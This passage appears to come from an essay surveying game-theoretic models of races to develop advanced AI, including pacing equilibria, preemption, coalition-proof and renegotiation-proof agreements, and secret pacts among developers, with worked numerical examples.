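The calculation treats all the firms as alike, so it leaves out the main reason to worry about large groups, which is that they are more likely to include a firm eager enough to make the others race. Suppose one of five firms gains 30 per cent a year from racing while the other four gain 20, and B is 10 per cent for all of them. That firm will pace only if the hazard is at least 10 per cent a year. If the hazard is 9 per cent, it races. The other four then race too, because the danger depends only on the most advanced firm and they can't remove it by holding back. If each firm independently has a 10 per cent chance of being this eager, the chance that at least one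 is eager is 19 per cent in a group of two, 41 per cent in a group of five and 77 per cent in a group of fourteen.

### If stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* studies a different kind of restraint. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends when the last firm stops. Firms that stop keep earning profits from what they have already built.

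Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a race has a ceiling if every firm immediately sees when another stops. A firm developing alone gains from continuing as long as its profit grows faster than the hazard. The ceiling is the first moment at which this is no longer true for equally advanced firms, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium takes the technology past it.

Suppose, as before, that racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles every year. The ceiling comes after 4.3 years, when the hazard reaches 20 per cent. The firms stop then in every equilibrium of this example, and the chance of a disaster by that time is 24 per cent. If they could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop a year earlier and face a 12 per cent risk. Without that commitment they race for longer, because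 each firm ignores the profit that its progress takes from the other.

The proof works backwards from the last firm and extends to any number of firms:

1. If only one firm is still active at the ceiling, it stops, because continuing no longer pays.
2. If two are active, each knows that the other would see it stop and would then stop too. Stopping therefore ends the danger, and each prefers that to going on.
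3. If three are active, the first to stop leaves two, who will stop for the reason just given. The same argument applies to four firms, and so on.

Adding firms doesn't move the ceiling in this example, because the ceiling depends only on what a firm gains from its own progress. But adding firms can make the outcome worse compared with what the group would choose together. If a third firm raises the total loss from rivals' progress to 15 per cent a year, the firms would do best to all stop after 2.3 years, with a 5.6 per cent chance of disaster, but they still continue for 4.3 years.

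In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard depend on how many firms are active. Their ceiling then depends on the hazard a lone firm would create, because the last active firm stops only when that hazard is too great. If each of three firms adds a hazard that starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, all three may continue for up to 4.3 years, and the chance of disaster could reach 56 per cent.

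### When others see the stop too late

The first step of the proof still holds when news is delayed, because a firm that knows all its rivals have stopped will stop too. The second step fails because a firm that stops can no longer count on an immediate response. Until its rival notices, the rival keeps advancing and takes profit from the firm that stopped, which still faces the risk of disaster.

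Fudenberg and Koh analyse this case for two firms, assuming that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. When the hazard is constant and above α, racing forever is an equilibrium unless the average delay is shorter than

(h − α + β) / (rα).

With a hazard of 25 per cent a year, a discount rate of 30 per cent and the same profits as before, the threshold for the average news delay is 2.5 years. If news takes longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which they do stop. If news is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still put off stopping, since each would rather be second to stop, as in a war of attrition. When news is fast, the expected overrun is at most roughly proportional to the average news delay.

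When only two firms are racing, a firm that learns its rival has stopped knows it can end the danger by stopping too. If there is a third firm, it may still be racing, so stopping second is risky too. The induction resolves this problem when every firm sees everything immediately. The results on delay cover only two firms, so they don't show whether the first stop in a larger group would lead the other firms to stop.

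### Three zones of trust

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by giving each firm some chance of being a type that races no matter what. With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones.

- If each firm thinks there is less than a 78 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, neither ever stops in any equilibrium.
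- Between 78 and 88 per cent, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop immediately and another in which nobody stops.
- Above 88 per cent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is limited in every equilibrium. At 95 per cent, it is at most 14 per cent.

These boundaries depend heavily on the danger and the stakes. In the paper's own example, if one unit of time is a year, the danger is high enough to give a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. For the same delay, the boundaries are only 9 and 17 per cent, because even a small chance that the other firm will respond makes stopping worthwhile.

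News that arrives at an intermediate speed can lead to a worse outcome than slower news. In the same example, suppose each firm gives the other an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both wait and neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first only if news takes less than about seven months.

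The two-firm zones are only a rough guide to larger groups, but they suggest how much harder the requirement is to meet as firms are added. The danger remains if even one firm never stops. If each of a firm's rivals is 95 per cent likely to be willing, the chance that all of them are willing is 81 per cent in a group of five and 51 per cent in a group of fourteen. The first set of boundaries would put the group of five in the middle zone and the group of fourteen in the lowest.

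### Two states that choose once

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A racing state is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state never causes one but can still win, so pausing is more like running a slower, perfectly safe programme than observing a real moratorium.

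In the model, whether states pause depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable if C is at least 1.6. If C is above 8.9, a state pauses even when its rival races. Between these values, each wants to pause only if the other does. At C = 4, for example, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 31 per cent chance that its rival will. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two cutoffs to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

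This middle range is much like the one in which Fudenberg and Koh's firms can either race or pace. But the states move only once, so neither can threaten to resume racing, and a mutual pause depends on trust alone.

Roussel and colleagues justify using two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. They expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium, citing the early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. That model only partly supports this expectation, since adding teams sometimes makes its race safer.

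### If a rival will go ahead anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It models two players who could deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player who deploys
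- −(1 − π)D for the other.

The expected cost of disaster cancels out, so a player would rather deploy than follow whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 200. A player deploys if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but expects a loss unless it is worth at least 62.5. The paper calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". With a prize of 50, deploying is worth −10 and following is worth −40, so a rational player deploys. Doubling D to 400 raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

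The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about what a player expects its rival to do if the player holds back. In the preemption model, if a player doesn't deploy, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so waiting saves nobody. In the pacing model, the rival sees the player's restraint and holds back too, which removes the danger.

One can connect the two by letting q be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits, and giving both players 0 if nobody deploys. Deploying is then better when

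πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

A larger disaster (D) makes a player less willing to deploy, unless it is already certain that its rival will deploy (q = 1). With a prize of 50 and D at 200, a player deploys if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival will deploy. With D at 400, it needs to be at least 62.5 per cent sure.

It can also have the opposite effect on a player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If the player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, and expects the rival to deploy if it doesn't, going first is worth an extra 20 when D is 200. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worthless. Doubling D doubles this extra value.

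Rivalry also has opposite effects in the two models. In the preemption paper, sharing the prize removes the pressure to deploy early. With D at 200, giving the second player 44 per cent of the prize delays deployment until it is worthwhile for both players together. In the pacing model, pacing is easier to sustain when rivals would do more damage by racing. The effects differ because deployment ends the preemption game, so nobody can punish the winner afterwards and rivalry only adds to the temptation to deploy early. In the pacing model, firms keep competing after a violation, so the violator suffers from its rivals' response.

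Both approaches favour better monitoring, with one reservation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a leader can be careful while it knows its rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the end of the race, a laggard may learn from the same information that it is about to lose everything, and then rush out an unsafe system.

The paper also states, without working through the case, that the cost of disaster drops out for any number of players. That is true if each player expects somebody else to deploy anyway. Otherwise, the chance that somebody else deploys depends on the number of rivals. Suppose each rival would independently deploy with probability 10 per cent if a player waited. The chance that at least one deploys is then 10 per cent with two players, 34 per cent with five and 75 per cent with fourteen. In the example with a prize of 50 and D at 200, a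 player in a group of two waits, but a player in a group of five deploys. If D is 400, a player in a group of five also waits, but one in a group of fourteen still deploys.

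## Agreements that no group of players wants to break

In the pacing models, one firm speeds up alone and its rivals respond. Two firms might instead speed up together, and neither Nash nor subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out. Under several stricter concepts, an agreement must also withstand such joint deviations.

### Three developers and a pact between two

Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, each choose between holding back and racing. The other two can sabotage a lone racer, but one developer can't stop two that race.

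| Who races | Payoff to each racer | Payoff to each that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 3 |
| One developer | −1 | 2 |
| Two developers | 4 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | – |

All three holding back is a Nash equilibrium, because a developer that raced alone would drop from 3 to −1. But if A and B race together, each gets 4.

An agreement is a strong equilibrium if no group of players, of any size, can change strategies together so that every member gains while the other players keep theirs. The concept comes from Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*, published in 1959 and reprinted in 2025. Restraint by all three developers is not a strong equilibrium because A and B can both gain by changing strategies together.

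Strong equilibrium rules out an agreement if any group could gain by deviating together, even if the group's members would immediately betray each other. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker test for players who can talk freely but can't bind themselves. Such players can rely only on self-enforcing agreements, so a joint deviation counts against an agreement only if it is self-enforcing too. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, spell out what self-enforcing means, starting with single players and working up to larger groups.

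1. Any deviation by one player is self-enforcing, since that player has no partner who could betray it.
2. A joint deviation by two players is self-enforcing if neither could gain by changing strategy again alone.
3. A joint deviation by three is self-enforcing if none of them could gain by changing again alone, and no two could both gain from a further deviation that is itself self-enforcing.
4. For larger groups, the test is the same and uses the results for all smaller groups.

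An agreement is coalition-proof if no group, including the group of all players, has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. In the example, if A left the racing pact and held back, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2, and B's would too if B left. The pact is therefore self-enforcing, so restraint by all three is not coalition-proof.

The only coalition-proof outcome in this game is for all three players to race, even though each then gets 1 and would get 3 if they all stopped. If they all agreed to stop, two of them would soon break the agreement and race together. If only A and B agreed to stop, they would get 2 each, but either could then get 4 by racing alongside C again.

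Now suppose that either racing partner can betray the other, for example by taking their joint results and locking the other out. While C holds back, the partners' payoffs are as follows.

| | B keeps the pact | B betrays A |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pact** | 4, 4 | −2, 5 |
| **A betrays B** | 5, −2 | −1, −1 |

Once the two are racing, each does better by betraying the other, much as two truel players who gang up on the third may then turn on each other. A developer that expects betrayal would rather hold back and get 2. No racing pact between two developers is now self-enforcing, and no outcome gives every developer more than 3, so restraint by all three is coalition-proof. It still isn't a strong equilibrium, because A and B would both gain from racing together if they could trust each other.

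### Why strong equilibria are rare

A strong equilibrium has to withstand deviations by every group of players, counting single players as groups. There are seven such groups with three players and 16,383 with fourteen. A Nash equilibrium has to withstand deviations only by single players, so with fourteen players there are only fourteen to consider.

Larger groups can also want to break every agreement that smaller groups would keep. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Moreno and Wooders give as an example, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both players would gain by switching together to cooperation, so the game has no strong equilibrium. Mutual defection is still coalition-proof, because either player would defect again after the switch.

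Strong equilibria can also fail to exist because, in every possible partnership, one partner and an outsider would both gain by pairing up instead. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, use a classic problem in which Ann, Bella and Carol must decide which two of them will share a room. Ann would most like to room with Bella, Bella with Carol, and Carol with Ann, and each prefers any roommate to none. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing with each other instead. Every other pair can be broken up in the same way. Alliances among states can shift for the same reason.

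Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium either. In Moreno and Wooders' three-player version of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 win a penny each if all three choices match, and otherwise lose a penny each to player 3. In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 can gain by switching together. The problem disappears if they can both follow a single coin toss, which they must hide from player 3. Player 3 then wins half the time, everyone breaks even on average, and no group can do better.

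Repetition makes strong equilibria easier to find. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, summarises his earlier theorem, which links strong equilibria of a repeated game to what groups can achieve in a single round. In the developers' game without betrayal, C can punish A and B by racing in every later period. A and B can then average at most 2 each, which they get by holding back. If the players care only about long-run averages, restraint can be part of a strong equilibrium. But a strong equilibrium doesn't require C to want to carry out its threat, and C would get −1 from racing alone if A and B did hold back.

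### When outsiders respond

Coalition-proofness allows only members of the deviating group to change strategy again. In the game without betrayal, C must keep holding back while A and B race, even though joining them would raise its payoff from 0 to 1. A and B would then also get 1 each, so they wouldn't start the race if they expected C to join soon. Xue (1999) makes this objection in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* with a similar three-player game.

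How soon C must join to make the pact unprofitable depends on how much A and B value future payoffs. If a payoff loses 5 per cent of its value for each month of delay, and all three would race permanently once C joined, C must join within about 21 months. If A and B could finish the race before then, C's response would come too late.

Xue also objects that coalition-proofness makes players short-sighted. It dismisses a joint deviation if one partner would want to change strategy again, even when the change would help the other partner too. In an example that Xue takes from the economist Michael Chwe, the only coalition-proof equilibrium pays three players 2 each. Players 1 and 2 could move together to an outcome that pays them 3 each. The concept rules this out because player 1 would then change again, even though that would raise both their payoffs to 4. (Player 2 could next take 5 and leave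 player 1 with nothing, but a player 1 who foresaw this could stop at 3.)

*Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (Chwe, 1994) allows any group to respond to any other and assumes that players consider the whole chain of possible reactions. Groups act publicly and can't make binding contracts. An outcome is stable if every deviation from it might end at a stable outcome that at least one of the deviators doesn't prefer to the original.

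Restraint by all three developers passes the test, because a race by A and B might end with all three racing. Racing by all three also passes, because if they all stopped, two might then race together and leave the third with 0 instead of 1. A race between any two developers passes too, so the test rules out only a lone racer. It rules out so little because one possible bad ending is enough to deter a group, however unlikely that ending is. The test therefore gives a reason why restraint might last but doesn't predict that it will.

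Foresight can also make restraint less stable. In another of Xue's games, three players get 2 each in a strong equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 change strategies together, they still get 2, but player 3's payoff falls to 0. Player 3 can then raise its payoff to 1 by changing its own strategy, which also raises the other two players' payoffs to 3 and 4. A farsighted pair would therefore make the first move even though it brings no immediate gain. Two AI developers might start a race that doesn't benefit them at first because they expect a third to give up and sell them its chips.

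### Pacts of limited size

Large conspiracies are hard to organise, so it may be enough for an agreement to withstand small ones. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues call an equilibrium k-resilient if no group of up to k players can deviate together in a way that benefits any of its members. This is stricter than strong equilibrium in one respect, because it also rules out deviations that help one member but harm the others.

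A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. Restraint by the three developers is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. The lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* contain a very similar game and warn that k-resilient equilibria with k above 1 generally don't exist.

When a k-resilient agreement exists, only groups of more than k players might gain by breaking it together. Suppose that fourteen developers have agreed to hold back, and that those who keep the agreement can stop any racers they outnumber by at least two to one. Ten developers can stop four, but nine can't stop five. If developers gain from racing only when they can't be stopped, the agreement is 4-resilient, and the others need to worry only about pacts of five or more. However, k should be a count of separate decision-makers. If one company bought three of its rivals, it would need only one other developer to form a pact covering five of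 the original fourteen.

Abraham and colleagues prove that k-resilient equilibria exist for two cryptographic tasks if the players would rather learn the result than not. One is secret sharing, which splits a secret among several people so that they can recover it only if enough of them cooperate. The other is multiparty computation, in which people calculate a joint result without revealing their own data. Developers might use such methods to check their total computing power against an agreed limit without revealing their individual figures. The proofs cover only the calculation, so they don't ensure that developers will enter true figures or respect the limit.

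*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* adds that large systems also need protection against players who behave irrationally. In the three-developer game, if one developer raced for no good reason, the other two developers' payoffs would each fall from 3 to 2, and nobody would gain.

### Agreeing to forgive

All the players can also deviate from a punishment together. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) starts from a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

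| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Grim trigger would leave both players with 0 forever after one defection, so both would rather forgive the defection and go back to getting 2 each. If they expect to forgive it, the threat won't deter either of them from defecting.

Farrell and Maskin therefore look for equilibria in which the players never all prefer another part of their plan to the part they are supposed to carry out. They call these equilibria weakly renegotiation-proof. The following punishment meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma.

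1. If player 1 defects, then in the next period player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects.
2. Both players then return to cooperation.
3. If player 1 refuses to cooperate during the punishment, the punishment starts again.

Player 2 gets 3 during the punishment and 2 from cooperation, so it does not want to forgive early. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 in the next period, so it is deterred if the discount factor is at least one third. It accepts the punishment under the same condition, because by refusing it would also gain 1 now and lose 3 in the next period.

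Grim trigger also needs a discount factor of one third in this game, so ruling out punishments that both players would abandon does not make cooperation harder to sustain. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) establishes this result, which Farrell and Maskin describe as untypical. The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because one player can be held to its worst payoff while the other does better than under cooperation.

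In general, a pair of payoffs can survive renegotiation between patient players if there is a suitable punishment for each of them. During the punishment, the offender must get less than its agreed payoff even if it responds as well as it can, and the punisher must get at least its own agreed payoff. (Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof and corrected it, and the result still holds.)

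This condition limits collusion between firms. Without renegotiation, two patient firms could divide a monopoly's profits in any proportion that left each something. With renegotiation, Farrell and Maskin find that each firm must get more than a ninth of those profits if the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and almost a third if they compete on price. A price war harsh enough to punish one firm also leaves little profit for the other, so a firm with most of the profits would rather forgive the other firm's cheating.

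Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same basic definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. Both pairs also considered stricter versions, which compare an equilibrium with other credible equilibria that the players could switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stricter version may have no solution. Bernheim and Ray's always has one, but for some discount factors its only solutions in the prisoner's dilemma go through cycles.

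Some researchers doubt that players can forgive so easily. Farrell and Maskin describe models in which any player can insist on the original agreement, so harsh punishments can survive. A law or treaty that denied victims the choice to forgive might have a similar effect.

Fudenberg and Koh's two ways of enforcing a slower pace of AI development differ in whether both firms would want to call off the punishment. Under grim trigger, a violation leads to a permanent race, and both firms would rather go back to pacing. Under the more forgiving strategy, the violator waits while its rival gains market share, so the rival has little reason to end the punishment early.

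A violator can also pay the others not to punish it. Suppose that in the three-developer game the other two can sabotage a lone racer. They get 2 each if they do and 1 each if they don't, so they prefer sabotage. But the racer gets 7 if it isn't sabotaged, so it could offer each of them 1.5, raising their payoffs to 2.5 and keeping 4 for itself. Everyone would then be better off than after sabotage, and the racer would also be better off than if it had held back. If the racer can make such offers, the threat of sabotage deters it only if sabotage gives each punisher at least 3, which is what they would have received had the racer held back. Sabotage alone rarely gives punishers that much, but confiscating the violator's chips or taking over its customers might.

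### Punishing one partner in a pact

Farrell and Maskin doubt that their concepts suit games with more than two players, because a smaller group might renegotiate without the rest. Ali and Liu address part of this problem. In their model of a repeated game, a group can agree to deviate in the current period but can't commit to what it will do later. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no group, at any point in the game, can make all its members better off by such a deviation.

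Grim trigger fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma. During the punishment, both players would gain by cooperating for one period, even if they expected the punishment to resume afterwards. Ali and Liu prove that any plan in which players always behave alike has the same weakness, unless the players would cooperate without threats.

One way to deter a group from deviating is to punish only one of its members. A group deviates only if all its members agree, so making one of them worse off is enough to stop it. If no two players' interests coincide completely, sufficiently patient players can sustain the same payoffs against groups as they can against single deviators under the folk theorem.

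The three developers can use a simple plan of this kind, if we leave out betrayal.

- All three hold back.
- If any group deviates, the plan names one of its members as the scapegoat. In the next period the scapegoat holds back while the other two race, and then all three hold back again.
- If the scapegoat races during its punishment, the punishment starts again.
- If a punisher joins any deviation from the punishment, the punisher becomes the next scapegoat.

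Suppose A and B race together and A is the scapegoat. A gains 1 in the first period and loses 3 in the next, so it refuses to join the pact if the discount factor is at least one third. The same discount factor is enough to make A accept its punishment. The punishers get 4 instead of 3, so they won't agree to forgive A for nothing. A could pay each of them 1 to forgive it, but that would leave it with 1 instead of 3. A discount factor of one half would still deter it.

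This plan punishes racing with more racing, which is acceptable only if the payoffs already include all the danger. If a race by two developers could cause a catastrophe, the punishment would have to benefit the other two more safely, for example by giving them the scapegoat's computing power.

Partners may also compensate the scapegoat in advance. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and B pays A 1.8 to join the race, knowing that A will be the scapegoat. Over the two periods, A's and B's payoffs are then each worth 5.8 today, compared with 5.7 from restraint. B gains despite the payment because it will get 4 while A is being punished. If C can see the payment, the plan can make B the scapegoat instead, and B will refuse to pay. If the payment is secret, C doesn't know which of them to punish.

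Ali and Liu show that secret payments let a group act like a single player. In one of their examples, a buyer and two suppliers can divide a surplus of 10 into 4, 3 and 3 when all payments are public. When a supplier and the buyer can pay each other secretly, the buyer gets the whole 10.

Restraint among the three developers can continue even if they can pay each other secretly. If C races, A and B can get at most 4 in total, which is less than the 6 they get from restraint. Ali and Liu's theorem then implies that restraint is possible if the developers are patient enough, but the punishment has to lower the pair's combined payoff instead of shifting it from one partner to the other. If C had shut down permanently and so couldn't race, A and B could always get 8 in total. Restraint would then be impossible to sustain, however patient the developers were, if A and B could pay each other secretly.

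### Mergers, shared projects and secret pacts

A merger turns a joint deviation into a decision by one player. If A and B merge, their combined payoff is 6 if everyone holds back and 8 if they race while C holds back, so restraint is not even a Nash equilibrium. Before the merger, restraint was coalition-proof because partners in a joint deviation could betray each other. The merger removes that possibility, and C can't punish one partner separately. C's main protection is to race as well, which would leave the merged company with 2.

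Partial ownership can have the same effect. If A and B each own a share s of the other, A gets 5(1 − s) − 2s, or 5 − 7s, from betraying B and 4 from keeping the pact. A stake of one seventh, about 14 per cent, is therefore enough to make the racing pact self-enforcing. To judge this danger, other developers need to know who owns stakes in whom and who controls training decisions. Company filings and merger reviews can supply much of that information, although the size of a stake doesn't always show how much influence its owner has.

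In a shared project, the partners remain separate, so each still risks the other copying the models and leaving. They can reduce that risk by auditing each other or by requiring both partners' approval before anyone can use the models' parameters. These safeguards help a joint safety project, but they would also make a racing pact more stable. If they reduce the gain from betrayal from 5 to less than 4, A and B can safely race against C. The partners need to see how each of them uses the shared work, while C needs to know how fast the project is advancing, which it could learn if outsiders had the right to inspect the project. Admitting C as a member would help only if A and B couldn't later leave together with the results.

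Deterring a secret pact requires the most information. Under the scapegoat plan with a discount factor of 0.9, C must have at least a 37 per cent chance of detecting a one-period race by A and B. C must also identify at least one of them and detect any payments between them. Evidence that somebody in the industry is racing, without showing who, would justify only punishing everyone, and the developers might soon agree to abandon that punishment.

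The partners in a secret pact also have an information problem, because they must check on each other without leaving evidence for outsiders. An agreement can exploit this by offering an amnesty and a reward to the first partner who reports the pact. If reporting is worth more than the payoff of 4 that each partner gets from racing, the pact is no longer self-enforcing.
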